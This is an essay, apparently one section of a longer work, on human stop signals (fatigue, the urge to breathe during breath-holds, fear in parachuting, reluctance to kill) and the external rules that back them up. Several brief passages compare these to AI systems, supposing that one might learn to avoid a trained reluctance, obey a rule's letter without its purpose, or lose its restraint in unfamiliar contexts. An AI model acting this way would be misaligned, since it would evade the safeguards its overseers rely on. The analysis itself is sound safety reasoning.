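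An experiment on rats suggests another way the warning could fail. Morozova, Yoo and colleagues (2016), in *Amphetamine enhances endurance by increasing heat dissipation*, ran six rats on a treadmill at room temperature, once after a dose of amphetamine and once after salt water. The rats lasted 17.3 minutes with the drug and 14.8 without it. They stopped at the same core temperature, about 40°C, but reached it later with the drug because they lost heat faster. The researchers did not measure muscle temperature, but they estimated from a model of heat flow that the muscles were hotter at the end of the drugged run than at the end of the undrugged one. If core temperature is the main cue to stop, the drug delayed that cue while the muscles, which heat can also damage, kept warming. The finding may not apply to a cyclist on Ventoux, because it comes from rats in a mild room.

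Sporting bodies responded by banning the use of stimulants to suppress fatigue. The IOC's *1967*, a history of the International Olympic Committee's Medical Commission, says that the furore over Simpson's death convinced the committee that it had to confront doping. The leading riders of the time strongly opposed drug tests. Each had a reason to take whatever his rivals were taking, even if all of them would have been safer without it, and a ban that applies to everyone can remove that reason.

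### A ceiling on energy use

Behind the felt limit there is a harder one. Thurber, Dugas and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events reveal an alimentary limit on sustained maximal human energy expenditure*, collected measurements of the energy people use in events lasting from half a day to several months. They expressed each as a multiple of the person's basal metabolic rate, the energy the body uses at complete rest. The highest multiples fell steadily as events got longer, close to this line:

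maximum multiple = 8.78 − 2.73 × log₁₀(days)

That gives about 8.8 times the basal rate for one day, 6.1 for ten days and 3.3 for a hundred. The multiple falls to 2.5 after about 28 weeks, where the researchers think it levels off.

The longest race studied was a run across the United States, in which people covered roughly a marathon a day, six days a week, for up to 20 weeks. Three runners had their resting energy use measured near the start and the end. They burned 3.76 times their resting rate in the first week and 2.81 times in the last. Shorter distances and lighter bodies explained only part of the drop. Across all the finishers, energy use fell by about 600 kilocalories a day more than those changes explained, perhaps because the runners moved less outside the race or because other organs used less energy.

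Thurber and colleagues think the gut limits sustained energy use because it can absorb only so much energy from food. Volunteers who overate while barely moving absorbed energy at about the same maximum rate as endurance athletes, roughly 2.5 times the basal rate. Anyone who uses more than that has to burn stored fat and other tissue, which will eventually run out. However, some Tour de France cyclists and elite skiers used three to five times their basal rate without losing much weight. They may have had unusual guts or taken in energy in unusual ways, such as through glucose drips.

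In *Ultra-endurance athletes and the metabolic ceiling*, Best, Sadhir and colleagues (2025) tested the proposed ceiling of 2.5 times the basal rate on 14 athletes who seemed likely to exceed it. They measured energy use in races and training weeks, then used training records to estimate it over longer periods. The average was 2.43 times the basal rate over 30 weeks and 2.39 over a year. Four athletes went above 2.5, and the highest reached 2.74. A ceiling of exactly 2.5 is therefore wrong for some people, though none of these athletes went far above it.

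People can burn energy much faster over short efforts. *Extreme energy expenditure during a 200 km three-day open-water swim* describes a swimmer who used about 14,700 kilocalories a day, over six times the basal rate. That is still below Thurber's line for three days. Scientific American's *Is There a Fundamental Limit to Human Metabolism?* quotes the endurance athlete and former anthropologist Bryce Carlson, who wonders whether the long-run ceiling is absolute or one "that we just haven't passed yet". Some ultramarathon runners now take in 500 kilocalories an hour for 15 hours, and if the gut sets the limit, better sports food might raise it.

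Determination can overcome the feeling of fatigue because that feeling limits people through their choices, but it doesn't help the gut absorb more food. To absorb more, a planner would have to change the body or bypass it, which is much harder than ignoring tired legs. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be a cap on its computing power, which restricts the system regardless of what it has learned to avoid.

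### Driving by the clock

Sleepiness is a different kind of fatigue, and people can feel less of it than is safe. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues showed this in a 2003 study of 48 healthy adults, some of whom spent four or six hours a night in bed for two weeks. Their attention and memory kept getting worse, until on some tests they did as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. But their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then nearly levelled off. By the end, people on four hours didn't report being significantly sleepier than people on six.

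Louise Reyner and Jim Horne tested people who were short of sleep in a driving simulator. The drivers knew they were sleepy before they drifted out of lane, but some underestimated how likely they were to fall asleep. Many long-haul truck drivers are also paid by the mile, so those who notice they are sleepy have a reason to keep driving.

Regulators therefore set fixed limits on drivers' hours. In the United States, a truck driver carrying goods may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and must first have had 10 hours off in a row. The driver also needs a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving, and may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8. The country has had such limits since the late 1930s, so regulators already distrusted drivers' judgement long before Van Dongen's experiment.

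There is some evidence that long hours at the wheel are dangerous. A 1987 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that truck drivers who had driven for more than 8 hours had almost twice the crash risk of those who had driven less. But hours driven are only a rough measure of sleepiness. A driver who slept badly may be dangerous at four in the morning with nine legal hours left, while a well-rested driver still has to stop at the legal limit.

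Researchers have found it hard to show that enforcing the limits more strictly prevents crashes. Drivers recorded their hours on paper, which made cheating easy, until the government began requiring electronic logging devices in December 2017. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared small trucking companies with the largest ones, most of which already had the devices. Violations of the hours rules fell sharply at the small companies, but the researchers found no clear fall in crashes, and speeding and other unsafe driving increased.

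The likely explanation is that drivers who could no longer hide extra hours tried to cover the same distance within the legal limit. They obeyed the limit without adopting its purpose, and it did not stop them from driving faster. Similarly, a coding assistant that habitually avoids delete commands can still overwrite a file.

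## The urge to breathe: breath-hold diving

A diver can run dangerously short of oxygen without feeling much need for air, whereas drivers who are short of sleep at least feel somewhat sleepy. This happens because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, while staying conscious depends on oxygen. Breathing is therefore the clearest case of a stop signal that can fail to track the quantity it protects, and researchers can measure both gases in real time.

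The mismatch does no harm in everyday life because someone who stops breathing uses up oxygen and builds up carbon dioxide at the same time, so either gas would serve as a warning. Baker, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *The physiology of survival*, explain that carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and that sensors in the brainstem and in large arteries respond to the acidity. The artery sensors also respond to low oxygen, but carbon dioxide usually produces a strong urge to breathe before oxygen falls that far. Breathing a high dose of carbon dioxide can cause panic even in people without a working amygdala, a brain region important for fear.

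Physiologists describe the amount of each gas by its partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that the gas contributes. Air at sea level has a pressure of 760 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and oxygen, which makes up 21% of it, contributes 160. In the lungs, oxygen is normally about 100 mmHg and carbon dioxide about 40. According to *The experience of drowning* (Tipton and Montgomery, 2021), people holding their breath in air for as long as possible give up when, on average, oxygen has fallen to 62 mmHg and carbon dioxide has risen to 54. Healthy people faint when the oxygen in their lungs falls to between 30 and 38 mmHg. The urge to breathe therefore normally forces adults to take a breath well before they would faint.

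### Over-breathing before a dive

Breathing hard before a dive (hyperventilation) can remove that margin. It flushes out carbon dioxide but adds little oxygen, because the blood leaving the lungs is already about 98% saturated. The diver starts with less carbon dioxide, so the urge to breathe comes later, while the muscles keep using oxygen.

Pernett, Bergenhed and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of hyperventilation on oxygenation, apnea breaking points, diving response*, tested 18 volunteers with little or no experience of breath-hold diving. Each volunteer lay with their face in cold water and held their breath five times after normal breathing and five times after 15 seconds of over-breathing. Over-breathing lowered the carbon dioxide in their lungs at the start of each breath-hold from 29 mmHg to 17, but raised oxygen only from 122 to 137. The 29 mmHg after normal breathing was already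 below the usual 40, perhaps because people breathe more when they are about to hold their breath.

The volunteers held their breath for 133 seconds on average after over-breathing and 111 after normal breathing. They gave up at nearly the same level of carbon dioxide both times, 38.5 and 40.3 mmHg, but with less oxygen left after over-breathing. The researchers found no real difference in blood oxygen at the same number of seconds into each kind of breath-hold. So over-breathing had delayed the point at which people wanted to stop but hadn't helped the body save oxygen.

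These volunteers were resting, and on average they were far from fainting. But when they over-breathed before each attempt, their lowest blood oxygen saturation fell from 94% on the first attempt to 87% on the fifth, and in four people it fell to 75% or below. It showed no such decline after normal breathing. Swimmers use oxygen much faster than people lying still, and they often make several attempts in a row.

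Over-breathing dulls the urge to breathe, much as fentanyl dulled the signals from the legs of Amann's cyclists. The urge can also lag behind the loss of oxygen without over-breathing. *Aggravated hypoxia during breath-holds after prolonged exercise* (Lindholm and Gennser, 2004) mentions reports of swimmers who nearly drowned this way after long exercise. Such exercise makes the body burn more fat, which yields only about 0.7 molecules of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen used, compared with 1 for carbohydrate. The swimmer therefore builds up less carbon dioxide, and feels less urge to breathe, for the same loss of oxygen.

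### Blackouts in pools and at sea

The physiologist Albert Craig collected the classic cases of swimmers who lost consciousness this way. Baker and colleagues recount that he described eight in 1961 and another 58 in 1976. Of those 58 swimmers, 23 died. Almost all were male, most often aged 16 to 20, and all had a reputation as good swimmers or divers. About 80% of the cases happened in pools with lifeguards. Craig's breath-holding experiments suggested that a swimmer might die within two and a half minutes of losing consciousness.

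Many people in these early cases had a goal, such as holding their breath longer or spearing a fish. This gave them a reason to mute the urge to breathe by over-breathing beforehand and to override whatever urge they still felt, and they could do both in the same dive.

*Snorkelling and Breath-Hold Diving Fatalities in Australia* (Lippmann, 2025) reviews 317 deaths between 2000 and 2021. Heart disease probably contributed to many of them, especially among older snorkellers. Up to 34 people drowned after running out of oxygen during a long breath-hold, though this figure is uncertain because many of the incidents had no witnesses. Eight of the 34 were practising in pools, and six had others nearby who weren't watching them closely.

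In *Drowning deaths in Australia caused by hypoxic blackout, 2002–2015*, Franklin, Peden and Pearn (2018) found 22 such deaths, all among males and 12 in swimming pools. They point out that nobody can calculate the risk from these figures without knowing how many people hold their breath underwater and survive. Blackout deaths are rare, at about two a year in Australia, but the victims are often young people who swim well.

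### Fainting on the way up

Depth adds to the danger because pressure changes how much oxygen reaches the blood. The air above the sea exerts a pressure of about 1 bar (750 mmHg), and every 10 metres of water adds roughly another bar. A diver at 10 metres is therefore under 2 bar. Suppose that this diver has used up most of the oxygen in their lungs, so that it now makes up only 4% of the gas there:

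- at 10 metres, 4% of 2 bar is 0.08 bar, or 60 mmHg
- at 5 metres, 4% of 1.5 bar is 0.06 bar, or 45 mmHg
- at the surface, 4% of 1 bar is 0.04 bar, or 30 mmHg

At 10 metres the diver is still conscious, with about the same oxygen pressure as an ordinary person who gives up a breath-hold on land. But at about 3 metres on the way up, the pressure falls below 38 mmHg, the level at which some people faint. At the surface it is at the bottom of the fainting range. A real diver would be worse off, because swimming up also uses oxygen. With 8% oxygen left, the diver could surface at 0.08 bar (60 mmHg) and probably stay awake.

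The last few metres of the ascent are the most dangerous because the pressure falls by the largest proportion there. Rising from 20 metres to 10 reduces it by a third, from 3 bar to 2, whereas rising from 10 metres to the surface halves it. If the pressure of oxygen in the lungs drops below that in the blood, oxygen moves from the blood back into the lungs.

Carbon dioxide is the main cue to breathe, and its pressure in the lungs also falls on the way up, so the urge to breathe may not strengthen as the danger grows. *Cerebral hemodynamic and systemic physiological changes in trained freedivers completing sled-assisted dives* gives blood measurements from six divers who went down to 42 metres. The oxygen pressure in their arteries averaged about 200 mmHg at the bottom and 40 mmHg at the end of the ascent. Carbon dioxide pressure fell slightly, from about 36 to 33 mmHg.

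Trained divers can stay conscious with less oxygen than most people can, but they have little room for error. *Breath-Hold Diving* (Patrician, Dujić and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which divers lost control of their movements when the oxygen pressure in their exhaled breath was about 20 mmHg, but not when it was 23 mmHg.

### Thin air

The urge to breathe gives even less warning at high altitude. A pilot in thin air keeps breathing out carbon dioxide, so it never builds up as it does in someone holding their breath. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA, air at 18,000 feet (about 5,500 metres) contains the same percentage of oxygen as at sea level, but each breath delivers only half as much oxygen. Deliberately breathing faster doesn't help, and it removes too much carbon dioxide.

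Lack of oxygen also impairs the judgement a pilot needs to notice it. Tipton and Montgomery report that people with a moderate shortage may feel "serene unconcern", euphoria or a sense of power. According to CFI Notebook's *Supplemental Oxygen*, pilots lose the ability to correct the problem within 20 to 30 minutes at 18,000 feet and within 5 to 12 minutes at 20,000 feet. Unconsciousness follows soon afterwards. Our ancestors presumably never rose that high so quickly, which would have given natural selection little chance to produce a better warning.

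Regulators therefore set limits by altitude. Under the United States rule for private flights, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 91.211*, the crew must use extra oxygen after 30 minutes with the cabin at a pressure equivalent to 12,500 to 14,000 feet, and at all times above 14,000 feet. Above 15,000 feet, the operator must also provide oxygen for everyone else on board. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) was stricter for the crews of piston-engined airliners, who had to use oxygen above 10,000 feet.

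Airline passengers rarely need to know this because aircraft are designed to protect them. Under the general standard described in a 2023 FAA rule-making document, the cabin pressure altitude must stay at or below 8,000 feet in normal operation, and oxygen masks must appear automatically before it reaches 15,000 feet.

Altitude is an indirect measure of the oxygen in a pilot's blood, but it is more reliable than how the pilot feels. It is also a better guide to blood oxygen than hours at the wheel are to a truck driver's fatigue, because air pressure falls predictably with height and the pilot's desire to continue doesn't affect it. People who understood why the body gives so little warning of low oxygen used altitude as an external warning.

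### Bans, partners and surface checks

Divers have no gauge as convenient as an altimeter, so their rules mostly concern behaviour. The International Life Saving Federation tells lifeguards to discourage over-breathing and to go in quickly if a swimmer stops moving underwater. Guidance from Baker and colleagues, who include people from several British water-safety organisations, forbids athletes to over-breathe before underwater training or to train alone. It also tells pool lifeguards to discourage long underwater swims. In open water, each person holding their breath should have a partner assigned to watch them. Divers Alert Network's *Hypoxia in Breath-Hold Diving* (2016) says watching should continue for at least 30 seconds after the diver surfaces, because people can still lose consciousness then.

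Some measures check the diver's oxygen supply more directly. *The application of breath-holding in sports* recommends that supervisors measure blood oxygen where possible and stop the attempt if it falls to a threshold set in advance. Patrician and colleagues explain that in competitions run by the freediving body AIDA, a dive counts only if the diver surfaces, removes their mask or goggles and nose clip, makes an "OK" sign and says "I am OK", in that order. A diver whose brain is short of oxygen may fail this simple sequence, so the rule gives competitors a reason to turn back earlier.

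A sport's scoring can also tempt athletes to hold their breath longer. According to *In at the deep end*, recent changes in artistic swimming do this by giving underwater choreography most of the credit for difficulty. Officials have begun to cap breath-hold times at junior and lower levels.

It is hard to tell how well the warnings work. The medical reference StatPearls reports that US drowning deaths fell from 3.87 per 100,000 people in 1970 to 1.24 in 2000, but that deaths after over-breathing and a long breath-hold have not fallen. The Ama, professional divers who work in sessions of four or five hours, don't over-breathe and rarely report blackouts, according to Pernett and colleagues. Their record is encouraging, but they dive to earn a living and may have less reason than a competitor to stay down as long as possible.

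The case for close supervision is stronger, because a diver who blacks out can survive if someone responds at once. In *Hypoxic blackout in dynamic apnea*, Mulder, Löfquist and colleagues (2026) recorded a blackout by chance while monitoring 11 trained freedivers. The diver's blood oxygen saturation fell to 51%, and he or she blacked out at the end of a 100-metre underwater swim and recovered within five seconds.

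But having people nearby isn't enough if they don't recognise the danger. The deaths of two healthy young men at a New York City pool in 2011 led to a report by the CDC, the main US public health agency, called *Fatal and Nonfatal Drowning Outcomes Related to Dangerous Underwater Breath-Holding Behaviors*. It also describes a teenager who had worked as a lifeguard and hoped to join the Navy SEALs. Pool staff saw him repeatedly holding his breath underwater, but by the time anyone noticed he was unconscious, it was too late to save him.

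Andrew Baker, first author of the British guidance, came to the subject after his son George blacked out underwater. In 2022 the two were competing on holiday to see who could swim furthest underwater. On his fourth attempt, after a little over-breathing, George stopped moving. Baker, who was watching from the side, pulled him out, and he and his daughter, a medical student, gave chest compressions until George began to breathe. George recovered fully. Nobody in the family had heard of this kind of blackout.

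George could delay the urge to breathe without knowing what the urge protected him from, and delaying it nearly killed him. His father learned how the blackout happens and helped write rules that address the cause. An AI system could be in George's position if it learned to avoid triggering a trained reluctance before it understood what harm the reluctance prevented. If it understood the harm better and wanted to prevent it, it could build a better safeguard.

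Understanding the danger doesn't make people cautious if they want something else more. In *Dietary habits and self-reported hypoxic events in competitive freedivers*, nearly a third of divers reported at least one episode caused by lack of oxygen. Beginners reported few or none, and blackouts were most common among people with four to ten years of practice. Experienced divers have had more years in which to black out, and they probably attempt harder dives. Lippmann finds that reports of over-breathing have become less frequent, largely because divers have turned to other methods, including training themselves to tolerate high carbon dioxide and low oxygen, but divers still drown.

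## Fear: parachuting, exposure therapy and safety rules

The urge to breathe responds to a change already happening in the body. Fear usually comes earlier, in response to a cue such as a height, a snake or a sudden noise, and often when no harm would have followed. In 1960 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk put babies on a board across the middle of a glass table. On one side a patterned cloth lay directly under the glass, and on the other it lay about a metre lower. All 27 babies who left the board crawled onto the shallow side at least once, but only three crawled onto the deep side, although the glass would have held them. Psychologists disagree about whether the babies were afraid or just cautious, but adults on a glass floor often feel afraid even when they know it is safe.

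Fear of heights protects people from falls, and its main cue is the sight of a drop. A parachute makes the drop survivable without changing how it looks, so most people who jump for the first time have to override their fear.

### Parachutists before a jump

Walter Fenz and Seymour Epstein, of the University of Massachusetts, studied parachutists in the 1960s because laboratory experiments rarely produced such intense fear. Fenz's *The Effect of Conflict-Producing Stress on Sensory, Perceptual and Cognitive Functioning* (1963) treats a jump as a conflict between wanting to go and wanting to back out. He adapted a theory in which both tendencies grow as the event approaches, but avoidance grows faster. This would explain why someone might sign up cheerfully weeks ahead and then balk at the aircraft door. The evidence for the theory was mixed. In one experiment, as rats got nearer, their avoidance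 of a shock increased more steeply than their approach to food, but another experiment found no difference in slope.

For a study published in 1965, Epstein and Fenz asked 33 novice and 33 experienced parachutists to rate their feelings at points before, during and after a jump. The novices' wish to avoid the jump grew until shortly before they left the aircraft. Among the experienced jumpers, it was strongest on the morning of the jump and then declined. Two years later, the researchers published recordings of heart rate, breathing rate and skin conductance (which rises with sweating) during the flight up. The novices' arousal rose until they jumped, whereas the experienced jumpers' arousal peaked early in the flight and was close to normal by the time they jumped.

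Fenz and Epstein concluded that experienced jumpers still reacted to the danger but had learned to inhibit the reaction, so it peaked earlier and faded before the jump. An early peak is also more useful, because fear in the morning may prompt a jumper to check the equipment, while fear at the aircraft door can only interfere with the jump.

Experience may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Fenz mentions that of 2,800 people who made a first jump at one large centre, fewer than 15% made a second. The experienced jumpers may therefore have been unusually calm from the start. Not everyone who repeated the recordings found an early peak. In a later sample of 36 male parachutists, the heart and breathing rates of novices and experienced jumpers rose and fell almost in parallel, although the two groups' heart rates were at different levels.

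Meyer, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Experience, cortisol reactivity, and the coordination of emotional responses to skydiving*, compared 29 first-time jumpers with 15 experienced ones, half of whom had made more than 200 jumps. Both groups were most anxious on arrival, about 90 minutes before the jump, and did not differ significantly in anxiety. The stress hormone cortisol rose in both groups, but less in the experienced jumpers. This comparison has two weaknesses. The first-timers jumped strapped to an instructor while the others jumped alone, and the experienced jumpers were too busy to rate their anxiety again just before boarding.

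Fear seems to persist through hundreds of jumps, probably in a weaker form. The evidence that it also shifts to an earlier time is older and less secure.

### Extinction and the return of fear

Laboratory work suggests why fear might persist. An animal that has learned to fear a tone because a shock follows it will gradually stop reacting if the tone sounds many times without a shock. Psychologists call this *extinction*, but experiments by Mark Bouton and others showed that the fear can come back.

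*Experimental renewal in human participants* describes a 1983 experiment by Bouton and David King as a classic. Their rats had learned to press a lever for food. In one chamber, the researchers repeatedly played a tone followed by a shock, until the tone alone made the rats stop pressing. The researchers then played the tone without the shock, a stage called extinction, for some rats in the same chamber and for others in a chamber that looked and smelled different. Both groups started pressing again during the tone.

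Bouton and King then tested all these rats in the original chamber. The rats that had gone through extinction there mostly kept pressing when they heard the tone. Those that had gone through it in the second chamber stopped pressing again, even though they had heard the tone without a shock just as often. Researchers call this return of fear *renewal*.

*Central amygdala micro-circuits mediate fear extinction* gives figures for the same effect in four mice that still remembered their extinction training a week later. In the chamber where they had undergone extinction, they froze for about 33% of the time while the tone played and 21% without it. In the chamber where they had received the shocks, they froze for 73% of the time with the tone and 35% without it. The mice froze somewhat more in the second chamber even without the tone, but the tone also increased freezing much more there.

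The usual explanation is that extinction adds a second memory ("this tone is safe") without deleting the first ("this tone means a shock"), and the surroundings help determine which one the animal acts on. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* notes that the animal tends to act on the older memory even in a place it has never been in. Fear can also return with time or after a mild reminder of the threat, according to *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents*.

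Extinguished fear does not always return. *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time* found that fear returned in rats that began extinction training one to three days after learning the fear, but hardly at all in rats that began within an hour, so very recent fears may be erasable. *Contextual Change After Fear Acquisition Affects Conditioned Responding* found that in people, a change of surroundings alters fear responses even before extinction is complete, so some apparent renewal may be a general effect of moving somewhere else.

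In *exposure therapy*, a patient faces a feared thing repeatedly and safely until the fear subsides. Someone who has become comfortable with spiders in a clinic may be frightened again by one in the bath. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* reports that the therapy works less well after a change of context, which is one reason therapists often have patients practise in several places.

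Training can thus get someone to act against a stop signal without removing the original reaction. Skydivers may be an example, and armies have trained soldiers to overcome a reluctance to kill. In Bouton's experiments, the later lesson failed when the surroundings changed. An AI system's trained reluctance is often a later lesson too, because the system has already learned a great deal from text. Experiments on rats cannot show whether neural networks behave the same way. If networks do, the reluctance might fail in an unfamiliar situation without the system planning to get round it.

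### Patient S.M.

Some people have lost most of their fear through brain damage. A rare disease destroyed both amygdalae of a woman known to researchers as S.M., but her intelligence, memory and language are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes the researchers' attempts to frighten her.

S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. When they took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although the shop assistant kept telling her they were not safe, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous,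 she said she was overcome with curiosity. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers round the dark corners and startled one of the actors with a poke in the head.

S.M. can feel other emotions, and after watching frightening films she correctly remarked that most people would be scared by them. Her knowledge of danger is largely intact, but it does little to restrain her. People have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues think this is probably in part because she has trouble noticing threats and learning to avoid them, though she also lives in a poor, high-crime area. She is only one patient, but her case suggests that knowing about a danger, and even claiming to avoid it, may not be enough to replace fear.

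S.M. can still panic when she feels she is suffocating. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes an experiment in which she and two other women with the same kind of brain damage took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. All three gasped, tried to tear off their masks and later described a panic that was new to them. Only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers panicked. Many of the volunteers had begun to sweat beforehand, and their hearts had sped up, but the patients showed no fear until they breathed the gas.

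Two of these women, identical twins, later received injections of a drug similar to adrenaline, which makes the heart pound and can cause breathlessness. *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues, 2016) reports that both became anxious but only one panicked. The other felt her heart pounding but no breathlessness. The amygdala may also help people notice changes inside the body, even though they can panic without it.

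At least two alarms therefore protect a person's life, one for threats they see or hear and another for signs of trouble inside the body. Losing the first left the second working, but the second is only a partial backup, because a knife or a cliff edge doesn't raise the carbon dioxide in a person's blood.

### Reserve parachutes, automatic openers and licences

Skydivers who override their fear need other protection, which they have developed over several decades. According to the United States Parachute Association's *How Safe is Skydiving?*, every parachute system includes a reserve. Every student and at least 90% of experienced jumpers also carry a device that releases the reserve automatically if the main parachute has not opened. The device works even if the jumper has fainted or lost track of height.

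Licences and rules also protect skydivers. The association's first licence requires at least 25 jumps and its highest requires 500. A skydiver needs 200 jumps before flying a wingsuit, a suit with fabric wings that lets the wearer glide. The rules set a minimum height for opening the parachute, so that the decision does not depend on when the ground starts to look frightening.

In 2025, the association's members made an estimated 3.47 million jumps and used their reserve parachutes about 4,777 times, or once every 726 jumps. Sixteen civilian skydivers died in the United States that year, a rate of 0.46 per 100,000 jumps. There were almost 300 reserve openings for each death. Some of the jumpers who used a reserve might have survived under a damaged main parachute, but many would probably have died without the reserve.

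The rate varies from year to year because there are few deaths. It was 0.51 deaths per 100,000 jumps in 2022, when 20 people died, and 0.23 in 2024, when nine did. Over longer periods it has clearly fallen, and the association's figures work out at about 0.91 for 2004 to 2008 and 0.35 for 2021 to 2025. Skydiving was more dangerous still in earlier decades. AVweb's *U.S. Skydiving Fatalities Reach Historic Low In 2024* (2025) puts the American average for the 1970s at 42.4 deaths a year, from far fewer jumps. *Recreational Skydiving—Really That Dangerous?* gives rates of about 5 per 100,000 jumps in Denmark from 1979 to 1983 and 1.7 in Sweden from 1964 to 2003, falling to 0.8 in the last ten years of that period.

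No one can say how much each safeguard has contributed to the decline in skydiving deaths. *U.S. Skydiving Fatalities Hit Record Low in 2024*, an article in the United States Parachute Association's own magazine, *Parachutist*, credits a combination of better equipment, training, emergency techniques and safety culture.

The devices also protect against some dangers better than others. USPA reports that many accidents now happen when a jumper, often an experienced one who is pushing the limits, misjudges a landing under a fully working parachute. A reserve does not help in these accidents. Parachutist (2025) describes research by Dominic McNeil and colleagues in which anxiety fell with experience, and warns that jumpers who become too comfortable have accidents. Fear may still protect jumpers from some dangers that the equipment does not.

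### BASE jumping

BASE jumping is parachuting from buildings, antennas, spans (bridges) and earth (cliffs). BASE jumpers face much the same fear as skydivers but have fewer safeguards. They usually carry only one parachute, because most jumps are too low to leave time to open another. The sport has no equivalent of the skydiving licence, although most beginner courses expect students to have made about 150 skydives.

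*BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley* (Brodmann Maeder, Andenmatten and colleagues, 2023) reports 39 deaths between 2007 and 2016 in a Swiss valley famous for the sport. Nobody had recorded the number of jumps, but the presidents of the Swiss BASE association estimated that it grew from about 5,000 a year to about 20,000. Those estimates give a death rate between 20 and 78 per 100,000 jumps. The number of jumps is better known at Kjerag, a cliff in Norway, where Culture Trip's *Adrenaline Junkies* reports 13 deaths in 55,333 jumps up to 2018, or about 23 per 100,000.

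American skydivers died at a rate of about 0.72 per 100,000 jumps from 2007 to 2016, so a jump at Lauterbrunnen was between 27 and 108 times as deadly. The gap in injuries is much smaller. Brodmann Maeder and colleagues cite an estimate that BASE jumpers are five to eight times as likely as skydivers to be hurt on a jump. The difference between the two gaps is roughly what one would expect if much of the extra danger comes from having no second chance when something goes wrong. *Injuries in alpine summer sports* reports that opening the parachute too low, or not at all, is the most common factor in BASE deaths, and skydivers' automatic openers protect against this.

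But missing safeguards are only part of the explanation. BASE jumpers fall close to rock, and many now wear wingsuits and can fly at more than 250 kilometres an hour. A reserve parachute would not save someone who hits a cliff at that speed. Of the 100 BASE deaths recorded in Switzerland since 1981, 62 involved wingsuits.

Most of the casualties at Lauterbrunnen weren't beginners either. Of the 106 people whose BASE experience the researchers knew, 86% had made more than 50 BASE jumps. Experienced people may make most of the jumps there, so this doesn't show that experience is dangerous. But Brodmann Maeder and colleagues suggest that experience may increase people's willingness to take risks as well as their skill. At Kjerag, the local club requires jumpers to have made 250 skydives, to have either made 15 BASE jumps or taken a one-day course, and to check that the rescue boat is running.

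## Reluctance to kill: military training and killing at a distance

A reluctance to kill protects other people, whereas the fear that BASE jumpers ignore mostly protects the jumpers themselves. This makes the reluctance to kill the closest human parallel to the restraint that developers try to train into AI systems. Learning what a bullet does to a body gives soldiers a reason to hold their fire only if they care about the person in front of them, and they may have strong reasons to shoot.

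Researchers disagree about whether people are born with this reluctance. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt proposed that humans have inhibitions against killing one another, and a 2011 article in Human Ethology Bulletin examined whether later research had vindicated him. If people instead learn the reluctance in childhood, the comparison with AI is closer, because AI systems also learn their reluctance.

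### Pretend violence in the laboratory

Someone might recoil from stabbing a person because they are concerned for the victim or because they find the act itself repellent. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) draw this distinction, but the two reactions nearly always occur together in real violence. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (*Simulating Murder*, 2012) separated them by having people perform violent-looking acts that hurt nobody.

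The experimenters recruited 108 adults aged 18 to 35. One group carried out five pretend attacks, four of them on a male research assistant. They hit his shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a fake trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in his face and drew a rubber knife across his throat. In the fifth, they smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third performed harmless actions that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf. All participants were told that the actions were pretend and that they could refuse any of them, and one person refused them all.

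The researchers measured stress by total peripheral resistance, the blood vessels' overall resistance to blood flow, which rises when the vessels tighten. In the minute before an action, it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform an attack, 34 in people about to watch one and 29 in people about to do something harmless. The gap was there even before anyone had performed or watched a first action.

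Both the people who performed the acts and those who watched knew that nobody would be hurt. If the stress had come only from imagining a victim's pain, both groups would have reacted about equally. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people also have an aversion to the look and movements of a violent act. They suggest that people learn this aversion, as when a child hits someone, sees them cry and comes to feel bad about hitting. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes the same kind of learning, in which an action that has turned out badly before feels bad even when the person knows it is harmless this time.

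The experiment has weaknesses. The physiological analysis excluded 33 people because of faulty equipment and other problems. Performers and watchers reported similar amounts of negative feeling, so they differed only in their physical responses. Pointing a gun at a stranger's face is also socially awkward, which might cause some stress even in a person with no aversion to violence.

Concern for other people also matters. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, a 2025 study of dementia, found that people who were less averse to harming others also showed less empathic concern and were worse at taking another person's perspective. Harm aversion was unrelated to executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control their behaviour.

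An aversion to the form of an act resembles a trained reluctance, while concern for the victim is closer to having restraint as part of one's goals. When a harmful act doesn't look violent, only the concern for the victim, of the two, would discourage it. Cushman and colleagues give the examples of signing a torture order and pressing the button that releases a bomb, and Soares draws a similar contrast between stabbing and bombing in his argument about AI.

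### Marshall's claim about riflemen

The best-known battlefield evidence for a reluctance to kill comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist who worked as a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that no more than 15 to 25% of American riflemen fired at the enemy in any one engagement, even when they were well trained and in danger. He blamed this partly on an upbringing that taught them to fear aggression. Peace Magazine's *On Killing* quotes his remark that "at the vital point" the soldier "becomes a conscientious objector". He later reported that 55% of soldiers fired in Korea and that nearly all did in Vietnam.

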